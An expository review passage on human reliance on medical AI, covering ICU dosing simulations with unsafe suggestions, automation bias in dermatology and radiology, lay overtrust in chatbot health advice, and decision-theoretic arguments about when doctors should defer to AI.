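The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of the 38. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) used the recordings to examine how doctors dealt with unsafe advice. The doctors' gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the suggestion was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the increase came from looking at the suggested doses. Their gaze settled on an explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe suggestions and 75 times with safe ones. This difference could be due to chance, but 19 doctors are too few to rule out a real one.

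The doctors also did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin significantly more often after an unsafe suggestion. They apparently recognised the danger without investigating how the AI had arrived at its suggestion. The most likely reason is that a doctor who has just written down a dose is alarmed by a very different one. The doctors still rated the explanations as useful, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but those who rated an explanation highly did not look at it more.

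#### Pressure from the nurse

Festor and colleagues also tested whether the nurse could talk doctors into accepting the AI's unsafe advice. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind with points about the technology and the law. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and let the dangerous dose go ahead. That is too few to estimate how often this would happen in a hospital, but it does mean that a doctor who distrusts the software may still follow it because someone at the bedside trusts it.

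#### How easy it was to refuse

Several features of the simulation made unsafe suggestions easier to refuse than they might be in practice. The errors were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the share of them that doctors stopped. The doctors had no time pressure and no other patients waiting. The researchers had told them that the system had done well on past data but that nobody had tested it on new patients during their treatment. Being asked every time whether to stop the AI would also remind doctors that it might be dangerous.

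The task was also slightly unfamiliar, because ICU doctors usually set a target for blood pressure or urine output and leave the nurse to adjust the doses. Some of their first choices may therefore have been less firm than they looked, which would make the high rate of refusal more impressive.

The unsafe suggestions resembled the kind that worries the MIT group in one respect: they came with no warning and looked just as confident as the safe ones. Most doctors refused them anyway. But the researchers didn't include a version that looked less confident, which might have led doctors to refuse some of the 13 unsafe suggestions they let through.

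### Taking part of the advice

A doctor who disagrees with a suggested treatment can still use some of it. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, showed this in a study of 24 ICU clinicians, who made decisions about real patients' records with advice based on the AI Clinician. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that most of them used the advice in some of their decisions. They sometimes ignored it, relied on it, or considered it as one more opinion. Often they did what the researchers call negotiating, following one part of a recommendation while rejecting or postponing another. A doctor might, for example, give the suggested fluids but wait before starting a vasopressor.

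In the October 2026 study, Sivaraman and colleagues examined whether this kind of selective use leads to good decisions. Their AI compares a patient with 100 similar past patients and recommends the treatment after which the fewest died. Using the records of 6,928 patients, they estimated that following its recommendations would have led to better outcomes than the doctors' actual decisions. But the advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases, such as when patients had abnormal results in at least five areas, including the heart, liver and kidneys. Doctors most want help with complex cases like these, because guidelines already cover the simpler ones.

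The researchers wrote up six complex cases and recruited 228 US critical care physicians, 92% of whom had at least five years' ICU experience. Each physician chose treatments for four to six of the cases, one of them without AI. For the others, they saw one of three kinds of AI advice, assigned at random. Five specialists who hadn't seen the AI's output had graded every available treatment from 1 to 7, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the highest grade for that case.

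| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation achieved 56.3%, far above the 31.8% in a simulation of physicians who always comply, so they clearly weren't following every recommendation. That gap doesn't show a benefit of AI, which is better judged against the 47.1% that physicians achieved alone. None of the three kinds of advice made a significant difference to that figure.

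The averages also don't show how often physicians followed the AI. Physicians chose its recommended treatment in 26.8% of cases when they saw it, compared with 8.0% when they didn't. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations. The effect of poor advice was especially clear among physicians who saw options to consider, who chose the poor options 17.8% of the time with AI and 1.8% without it. When the AI listed a good treatment among the options to avoid, the share of physicians choosing a listed treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

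These results are the best evidence from intensive care that bad advice can lead experienced physicians to treatments they would otherwise rarely choose. They don't prove that the physicians deferred to the advice, because the researchers didn't record their decisions before giving it. In cases this hard, a physician who picked a poor option may have been undecided between several treatments.

Poor recommendations did not lower the overall quality of decisions, apparently because many physicians adjusted them. The researchers arranged the treatments in a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other, and looked at how often physicians chose a treatment one step away from the AI's recommendation. Physicians who saw a good recommendation chose these neighbouring treatments less often than physicians without AI did, and those who saw a poor one seemed to choose them more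 often. For a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and very low blood pressure, the share of physicians who made a vasopressor conditional on her response to fluids was 24 percentage points higher after seeing the AI's recommendation. The AI could not have recommended this, because its list contained no conditional treatments.

When the recommendation was poor, the neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be optimal than those further away. The physicians' success in adjusting recommendations may therefore be due as much to the six cases as to their skill. Small adjustments might have worked less well in other cases, where the best treatment was further from the recommendation.

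Sivaraman and colleagues think a single recommendation helped physicians because it made them reconsider the patient. Only seven of the 228 participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder, five of whom had seen single recommendations. One wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". The screen also introduced the recommendation as a plan "you may want to consider", so physicians were responding to a fairly tentative suggestion rather than an answer presented as certain.

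### Why ICU doctors seem harder to mislead

The ICU doctors stopped 83% of unsafe suggestions, whereas the radiologists in the mammography study usually chose the wrong category when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Nagendran and colleagues cite an even starker result, in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong advice about a skin problem. Differences between the experiments could explain this contrast, so it doesn't show that ICU doctors are more independent by character.

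The most important explanation is probably the size of the error. An enormous dose of a familiar drug looks wrong at once, whereas a wrong diagnosis can fit most of the patient's symptoms. Results from within intensive care support this. In the 2026 study, physicians saw poor advice that wasn't absurd and adopted it about as readily as good advice, even though they were more experienced on average than the doctors who had refused the extreme doses.

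A doctor can also compromise on a dose. If she moves a fifth of the way toward a dangerous dose suggested by the AI, she ends up fairly close to her own figure and can still tell the researchers that she would stop the AI. The emergency doctor has no middle ground between a torn aorta and a heart attack. If the AI makes her a little less sure, her diagnosis either stays the same or changes completely. The same influence could therefore look like healthy scepticism in a dosing experiment and deference in a diagnostic one.

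The experiments also set different standards for success. ICU doctors only had to recognise that a dose was unsafe, even if the dose they chose themselves was mediocre, while radiologists had to name the exact category, which many would have failed to do without any AI. When researchers measured how often specialists gave up a correct diagnosis, the results were sometimes closer to those from the ICU. Dermatologists did so in about 14% of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted them, and the ICU doctors failed to stop 17% of the unsafe suggestions. The two figures measure different things, but they give little reason to think that the two groups respond very differently to wrong advice.

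The systems' reputations could also explain part of the difference. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, while the ICU doctors had heard that their system was unproven. If reputation caused the difference, the MIT group would be right about reliability. An experiment that varied only the system's record would need to include moderate errors, because almost all doctors might reject extreme ones regardless of the record.

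ICU staff may also be more cautious because their patients are so ill. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians in Atlanta, mostly from ICUs and emergency departments. Three-quarters said they would trust AI advice about a stable patient on an ordinary ward, but only 44% would trust it about a critically ill one. Most (79%) agreed that over-reliance on AI puts patients at risk. However, only eight of the 57 were ICU specialist physicians, and what doctors say about AI has repeatedly been a poor predictor of whether they follow it.

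This kind of caution has a drawback that grows as the software improves. Festor and colleagues point out that an AI meant to improve on current practice must sometimes recommend treatment that doctors would not have chosen. If doctors judge a recommended dose mainly by how far it is from their own, they will catch extreme errors but also reject unusual doses that would have helped.

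## Patients who receive wrong advice from AI

The ICU doctors recognised most of the dangerous doses because they had just chosen doses of their own. A patient at home with chest pain may have a hunch about the cause, but he has no reliable diagnosis to compare with an LLM's answer. If the LLM gives a plausible explanation for why he probably has heartburn, he can't tell whether the reasoning is sound. He may then take an antacid and go to bed, so no doctor gets the chance to notice any mistake.

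Many people could end up in his position. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which one in six American adults asked a chatbot about health at least once a month. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) mentions interviews with patients who had used a chatbot built into their health records. Some trusted it more because it was convenient and they didn't feel judged, particularly people from groups that have long distrusted the health-care system.

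Patients can defer to an AI only if they already have an answer of their own, and some don't. Some experiments therefore test whether people believe wrong answers, and others test whether people abandon their own.

### Telling good answers from bad ones

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (later published as "People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy"), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether the public notices when an AI's medical advice is poor. They collected 150 questions that people had asked doctors on the telemedicine site HealthTap, along with the doctors' replies, and had an LLM answer the same questions. Four physicians then rated whether each AI answer was accurate (yes, maybe or no). Based on their ratings, 56% of the AI answers had high accuracy and 44% had low accuracy.

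The researchers picked 30 answers of each kind, plus 30 by doctors, and showed them to 300 online participants in three experiments. In the first, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, close to chance, yet rated their confidence in these guesses at nearly four out of five.

In the second experiment, 96 people rated answers without knowing who had written them. They found the accurate AI answers more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about the same as the doctors' or slightly higher. They also said they would be likely to follow the inaccurate advice, some of which was potentially harmful, and to seek unnecessary medical attention. In the last experiment, people trusted accurate AI answers more when the researchers attributed them to a doctor.

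The "low accuracy" group could include answers that no physician had called wrong, because an answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" fell into it. The researchers sorted only the AI's answers by accuracy, and some of the doctors' answers look careless. One is full of typing errors, and another is largely the patient's own question pasted back. So it isn't very surprising that people liked the AI's answers at least as much as the doctors'.

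The AI's published answers don't sound especially certain. One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor's answer began with "No", while the AI's was that surgery might help but this was "not guaranteed". People may overtrust an AI even when its tone is cautious.

These results are ratings and stated intentions from participants who were reading strangers' questions and had nothing at stake. Someone who says she would follow advice about a stranger's headache might still call a doctor about her own.

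### The Columbia study of skin conditions

The Columbia University study, detailed in the preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), compared lay people with doctors. The version published in *Nature Medicine* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same numbers of participants.

In the first of two experiments, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 photos showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person had help from an AI that was right about ten photos and wrong about two. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. Nearly all of the gain came from people mistaking fewer harmless moles for melanomas. Accuracy on harmless moles rose by about 11 percentage points, and since half the photos showed melanomas, accuracy on those can have risen by only about one point.

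The table shows how people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, depending on what the AI displayed.

| The AI displayed | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Also a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Also similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Also an explanation by an LLM | +13.4 | −21.1 |

With only two possible answers, anyone who switched to a wrong AI answer must have been right before, so we can estimate the harmful switch rate. If people were initially right on 70% of the photos that the AI got wrong, as they were overall, those who read an LLM's explanation gave up at least 30% of their correct answers. Those who saw only the answer and confidence gave up at least 21%. Both lower bounds are below the 35% that Chanda and colleagues found among physicians in dermatology, though the tasks were too different for a proper comparison.

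The LLM's explanations were rarely false, but they tended to apply real warning signs to features that were only partly present or hard to make out. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation was that one half didn't match the other. Dermatologists know that harmless moles can be lopsided too. According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing, and the LLM made them more confident in their wrong answers.

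#### Whether doctors resisted the errors

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians looked at photos of skin diseases and typed their top three diagnoses. This task was much harder, and their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed, whatever kind of explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist an AI's errors because they can check its reasoning against what they know.

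The experiment is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have very few correct answers to lose. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI would have deferred completely without any change in her accuracy.

A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task partly addresses this. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong, and more of the students than of the physicians met this definition. But the AI was wrong in only two or three of each person's 12 cases. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still get all of those cases wrong about three-quarters of the time. The label therefore reflects lack of skill as well as deference. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had been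 less accurate before they saw the AI's answers.

#### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also randomly varied whether participants saw the AI's answer before or after making their own decision. Seeing it first increased the share of deferential participants among both lay people and physicians. The increase averaged 8.4 percentage points among lay people and was largest, at 19 points, among physicians who read an LLM's explanation.

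Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in doctors' resistance, but the evidence is weaker than its article suggests. The increase among lay people was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences. The physicians were split among eight versions of the experiment, about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference is only three or four people. The order made no difference to either group's final accuracy, which agrees with the Stanford and Microsoft trial.

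If the effect is real, it matters more for patients than for doctors. A doctor can make a habit of reaching her own diagnosis before she looks at the AI's, but someone who uploads a photo of a mole usually does so because he has no idea what it is, so he has no diagnosis of his own to compare with the AI's.

### When a voice assistant contradicts a self-diagnosis

Other patients already have a diagnosis in mind. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people, most of them under 35, read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each description, they picked one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A voice assistant then recommended a diagnosis and gave a reason in two or three sentences, and the participants chose again. The researchers had scripted the assistant to agree with each person four times and contradict them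 four times.

People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the assistant contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. They heard half of the recommendations in a warm, human-like voice with audible breaths and hesitations, and half in a flat, mechanical one. They rated the human-like voice as more trustworthy, but how often they switched did not detectably differ between the two voices, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference.

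The 45.7% counts all switches, harmful or not, because the researchers didn't score any diagnosis as correct. They had no medical training and wrote the cases from an artificially generated dataset. Many of the switches might have been improvements. Participants also started out only moderately confident, at about 4.4 out of 7, and the symptoms weren't their own. Still, a few spoken sentences were enough to change their minds nearly half the time.

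Agreement had a less visible effect. It raised people's confidence by almost a full point, whereas contradiction lowered it by only 0.09 on average. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues take this as a sign of confirmation bias, meaning that people gave more weight to advice that supported what they already believed. The averages don't quite show that, because people who switched after a contradiction were rating their confidence in a different diagnosis. Those who kept their diagnosis lost 0.36 points. Those who switched had presumably lost a good deal of confidence in their first diagnosis, but the average doesn't include that loss.

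Because agreement from an AI raises confidence, patients are also at risk when it confirms a mistaken belief. Someone who wrongly attributes his symptoms to heartburn has even less reason to see a doctor if the AI agrees.

### Getting an answer out of a chatbot

These experiments supplied the AI's answer, but real patients have to describe their symptoms first, and the answer depends on what they mention. Bean and colleagues tested this with 1,298 UK adults, who each read one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors and imagined being the patient at home. The participants named the conditions they had considered and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

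When the researchers gave the LLMs the full scenarios directly, the LLMs named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same LLMs did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People who used their normal methods had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than those who used an LLM. Using an LLM made people neither better nor worse at choosing what to do. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

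Some of the problems began with what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out some necessary information. Several people asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which seem likely to lead to false confirmation.

People also had trouble using the LLMs' suggestions. The LLMs' responses included a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as people's final answers did. On average, an LLM suggested 2.2 conditions, of which 34% were correct. People then listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

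Users seem to have relied on the AI too little in some cases and too much in others because they couldn't tell its correct suggestions from its wrong ones. Deference to the AI is a less likely explanation, since people who always deferred would have kept the correct suggestions as well as the wrong ones.

Sometimes nothing in the conversation could have warned patients that the advice was wrong. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. The evidence that the AI's apparent certainty influenced people's decisions is only anecdotal. One person explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another sensibly held back some information and later used it to test the model's suggestions.

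All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also acting out a scenario. People in real pain might describe it more fully or be too frightened to weigh the options.

### When the patient's AI contradicts the doctor

Many patients who consult an LLM go on to see a doctor, and some bring its answer along. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 patients for four weeks using diaries and interviews. The patients used LLMs to understand medical terms and to communicate and negotiate decisions with their clinicians. Unlike the participants in the experiments, they were dealing with their own illnesses. But with 25 people and no comparison group, the study can't show how often an LLM's wrong answer prevailed over a doctor's.

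Patients can lose some trust in a doctor who disagrees with an AI, but perhaps only when she recommends doing less. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher asked 1,606 US adults to imagine getting lung cancer scan results. The results called for either a repeat scan in six months or, if the risk seemed higher, more imaging immediately. Participants chose which option they wanted and rated the radiologist from 1 to 10.

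| Results came from | Followed the radiologist | Rating of the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| A radiologist alone | 63.0% | 7.45 |
| A radiologist and an AI that agreed | 63.3% | 7.55 |
| A radiologist who advised more testing than the AI | 64.5% | 7.58 |
| A radiologist who advised less testing than the AI | 47.9% | 6.82 |

When the radiologist and the AI disagreed, people seem to have leaned toward whichever gave the more worrying assessment. If they had just believed the AI over the radiologist, they would have abandoned the radiologist in both cases of disagreement. People who generally want everything possible done were the most critical of a radiologist who advised less testing than the AI, but those who prefer to avoid medical care didn't give that radiologist significantly more support.

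Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* describes an experiment in which 135 US adults discussed everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant. When the assistant disagreed, only people who found Dr. Alex human-like saw the advice as more uncertain and the doctor as lazier. The effect on uncertainty was especially strong among people who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

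In both experiments, the second opinion came from an AI on the medical side. A patient who has spent an evening with an LLM he chose himself may be more attached to its answer, and the doctor has no way of knowing what he told it. Columbia DBMI points out that the doctor must then work out what is wrong and also talk him out of what he already believes.

None of these studies tested whether a patient's conviction changes a doctor's diagnosis. The nearest evidence is from the ICU simulation, where a nurse persuaded two of 38 doctors to let a dangerous dose go ahead. A patient could influence a doctor more than a nurse could, because his account is part of the evidence. For example, a patient who arrives at the emergency department sure that he is having a heart attack, because an LLM gave him that answer, may dwell on the pressure in his chest and forget to mention the tearing pain in his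 back, which would have suggested a problem with the aorta. If the doctor enters his account into her own software, it may well return the same wrong answer. She would then face two opinions that contradict hers and seem independent, although both are based on the same incomplete account.

Patients probably put the most pressure on doctors when the right decision is to do nothing, because the radiologist lost support in those cases. If an LLM has persuaded a patient that his harmless mole is a melanoma, his doctor may find it easier to remove the mole than to argue.

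## When a doctor should defer to the AI

A doctor who gives up a correct diagnosis for an AI's wrong one has made an error, but not necessarily a bad decision. She had to choose before anyone knew the answer, and the AI may have been the better bet. The fourth premise of the MIT group's argument is that following it was a mistake given what she could have known at the time. The case against that premise is short:

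1. The AI is right more often than the doctor.
2. So when they disagree, the AI is more likely to be right than she is.
3. So the doctor should follow it.

AI now outperforms doctors on many diagnostic tests, and a doctor who knows nothing else about a disagreement should usually follow whichever performs better. But she often knows more. She may have noticed something nobody told the AI, or have reason to discount its stated confidence. One of the two possible mistakes may also be minor and the other deadly.

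### AI against doctors on diagnostic tests

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) reports the comparison closest to the emergency doctor's situation. The researchers gave o1, an OpenAI model from late 2024, the records of 79 real patients at a Boston emergency department. The model and two experienced physicians each proposed diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians graded the proposals without knowing which were the AI's. The table shows how often the model and each of the first two physicians found the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

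| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First assessment by a doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or the ICU | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least is known about a patient, though even there it led the better physician by only nine patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one of the cases. A patient with a blood clot in the lungs improved and then got worse, and the medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. The AI suggested instead that the cause was the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, and it was right.

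Brodeur's team compared second opinions, so the results don't show how o1 would have done against a doctor who had examined the patient. The model also worked from text alone.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a Microsoft study, tested a longer chain of decisions by turning 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step puzzles. The doctor or AI chooses which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis, while a separate language model holds the case file and releases findings on request. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of clinical experts, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

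Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that the system was 83% accurate in the study *Science* published in October 2026, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. A Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), gives 22% for generalists without such materials. It also reports 80% for the system and 47% for doctors on data from US emergency admissions, and mentions a new study with real patients in Boston. The 36% is a weak comparison, because in a hospital these cases would go to specialists or a whole team.

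*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight studies that compared AI with physicians, and the AI scored higher in all of them. Most of the studies used written cases or actors playing patients.

In some studies, AI has done less well at the early stage of a diagnosis, when the emergency doctor most needs help. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 LLMs on 29 written cases. The models were weakest at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and better at naming the final diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues tested whether o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, could list "cannot-miss" diagnoses, such as a torn aorta, from the triage information in a set of teaching cases. It typically listed 92% of them, which was not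 significantly more than physicians did.

### What deferring would achieve

If an AI gets more cases right than a doctor does, the cases that only the AI gets right must outnumber those that only she gets right. The cases where both are right, or both wrong, add equally to the two scores. Imagine 1,000 cases:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 680 | 70 |
| Doctor wrong | 170 | 80 |

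A doctor who never defers is right in 750 cases, and one who always defers is right in 850. Now take a doctor who tries to judge each disagreement on its merits. She switches to the AI's answer in 40% of the 70 cases where only she was right, and in 60% of the 170 where only the AI was right:

$$750 - 0.4 \times 70 + 0.6 \times 170 = 750 - 28 + 102 = 824$$

Overall, she makes 74 more correct diagnoses than she would have alone, despite 28 new errors in which she switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Counting only those errors would make her look like a victim of automation bias. She would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer, which would have caused 70 new errors but given her 850 correct diagnoses in total. Perfect judgement about when to accept it would have given her 920. If she still made the 28 harmful switches, she would have to accept the AI's answer in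 more than 75% of the cases where only it was right to beat 850.

Chanda and colleagues tested physicians in dermatology who were in much the same position. Over 736 decisions, the physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. The published counts imply that the LLM was right in 87.5% of the same decisions, about five percentage points more than the physicians were with its help. If they had always adopted its answer, they would have gained those points but lost every correct answer that it contradicted.

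### Doctors who reject good advice

Doctors often do worse with an AI than the AI does alone. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* includes three trials that measured both:

| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing six written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Managing five written cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Listing possible diagnoses for 302 published cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

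The top row comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Access to GPT-4 barely helped the doctors in that trial, although GPT-4 alone scored 18 points higher than they did. These averages don't prove that the doctors rejected good advice, since some may have asked the wrong question or not asked at all.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 professors and residents on 100 images of the ear, first without an AI and then, three months later, with one that was right about 95 of the images. In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these and rejected it in 104, and they were right in only 31.7% of the rejections. The three professors rejected the largest share of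 contrary suggestions, 34%. With the AI's help, they diagnosed 89.7% of the images correctly, compared with 93.8% for the senior residents.

Some of the professors' supposed errors may have been correct answers, though. An answer counted as correct if it matched the opinion of two ear specialists, who had also labelled the AI's training images. So a professor was marked wrong for disagreeing with the specialists whom the AI had learned to imitate.

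Other studies of specialists have found similar results. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners checking the gullet for signs of disease disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases, and experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust the AI. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians who disagreed with the AI and were wrong corrected themselves in only 35% to 47% of cases, depending on the physician.

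In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, medical students and the least experienced physicians were the most likely both to follow the AI when it was wrong and to ignore it when it was right. They were bad at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, so it would be a mistake to conclude that experts trust AI too little and beginners too much. Telling beginners to trust AI more, or less, would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

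In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (June 2026) tried to measure both over-reliance on AI and rejection of its correct answers. Three US physicians ranked the answers of three AI systems to 315 cases with images: OpenAI's o3 with tools such as literature search, o3 without tools, and GPT-4o. The researchers counted a wrong answer ranked first as over-reliance, and a correct answer ranked second or third as rejection.

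| | Wrong answers that physicians ranked first | Correct answers that physicians ranked lower |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with tools | 23.9% | 4.6% |
| o3 without tools | 27.4% | 52.9% |

Much of the 52.9% results from the study's method, because only one answer per case could come first. If both versions of o3 were right, at least one of them had to count as rejected, and if all three systems were wrong, the physicians had to "over-rely" on one of them. All three must often have been wrong, since even o3 with tools was right in only 34.9% of cases. The physicians also never gave their own diagnosis, so the study shows which answers they preferred, not whether they would have changed their minds.

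### Whether the average applies to this patient

The most common objection to deferring is that a doctor can learn little about an individual patient from an average. *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, a philosophical paper from October 2026, takes the strict view that no conclusion about an individual case follows from a system's performance across a test population.

Doctors can reasonably use population figures when deciding whether to defer to an AI about an individual patient. They already need such figures to interpret a patient's blood test. If an emergency doctor knows only that the AI is right in 85% of similar cases and that she is right in 75%, she has a good reason to side with the AI.

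The same paper's better point is that an AI's errors are systematic. They fall on whole groups of patients, in every hospital that runs the same model, whereas one doctor's mistakes are largely her own. Suppose the AI in the example correctly diagnoses only 40 of 100 patients with an unusual form of a disease, and 810 of the other 900. If the doctor correctly diagnoses 75% of each group, she does best to follow the AI for the 900 and her own judgement for the 100. That would give 810 + 75 = 885 correct diagnoses, 35 more than always deferring. This only works if she can recognise which patients have the unusual form.

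A doctor may also have information that the AI lacks. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a fictional case of a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lungs, kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. A well-tested AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The patient's doctor, Dr. Parker, prefers to monitor the patient without drugs, because she can see that the patient is stable and she has heard about earlier bad experiences with blood thinners.

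A doctor has good reason to hold firm if the AI lacks information that would change its answer. The doctor can often type in the missing information and see whether the answer changes, but this risks false confirmation. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* that what clinicians type can steer the AI towards harmful advice as well as accurate advice.

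### How overconfidence changes the answer

A doctor can also weigh the AI's confidence against her own. Suppose only two diagnoses are possible, A and B, and they were equally likely before anyone examined the patient. The doctor is 75% sure of A. The AI gives B at 95%, from evidence independent of hers. To combine the two opinions, she converts each into odds in favour of B and multiplies them:

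$$\frac{25}{75} \times \frac{95}{5} \approx 6.3$$

Odds of 6.3 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 86%. She should switch to B, even though she was fairly sure of A.

Now suppose the AI is overconfident, and is right only 70% of the time when it displays 95%:

$$\frac{25}{75} \times \frac{70}{30} \approx 0.78$$

The probability of B falls to about 44%, so she should not have deferred, but the screen looks the same in both cases. Poor calibration can therefore turn a sensible decision to defer into a wrong one, which is the strongest argument for the MIT group's concern with confidence. But it doesn't quite justify the fourth premise. If nobody has told the doctor that 95% really means 70%, she has reasoned correctly from a bad number, and the people who built or bought the system could have known better.

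The doctor should check her own confidence too. If she is right only 60% of the time when she feels 75% sure, the probability of B is 61% even with the overconfident AI, and she should switch to B after all.

Equal starting odds don't suit the emergency doctor, because heart attacks are far more common than torn aortas. Suppose that among patients like hers, nine have a heart attack for every one with a torn aorta. Her estimate and the AI's both already reflect this, so multiplying them counts it twice, and she has to divide by the starting odds once:

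$$\frac{25}{75} \times \frac{95}{5} \div \frac{9}{1} \approx 0.70$$

The probability of a heart attack is then only 41%, even if the AI's 95% is perfectly calibrated. Anyone could have said 90% before seeing the patient, because heart attacks are common, so the AI's estimate reflects very little additional evidence. The doctor must have found strong evidence against a heart attack to lower her estimate from 90% to 25%.

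These calculations assume that the two opinions rest on separate evidence. If the doctor and the AI are reading the same ECG and notes, she can't multiply the odds, and the decision depends on which of them reads such material better. In that case, the AI's track record counts for more and her hunch for less.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

Accuracy scores treat all wrong answers alike, but patients don't experience them that way. For the emergency doctor, wrongly giving the anti-clotting drugs may well be worse than wrongly delaying them. If p is the probability of a heart attack, giving the drugs does less expected harm than waiting only when

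$$p > \frac{\text{harm of wrongly treating}}{\text{harm of wrongly treating} + \text{harm of wrongly waiting}}$$

If wrongly treating is nine times as harmful as wrongly not treating, the threshold for treatment is 90%. The 86% from the first calculation would then be too low, and the doctor could be right not to act on the AI's answer despite accepting that it is probably correct.

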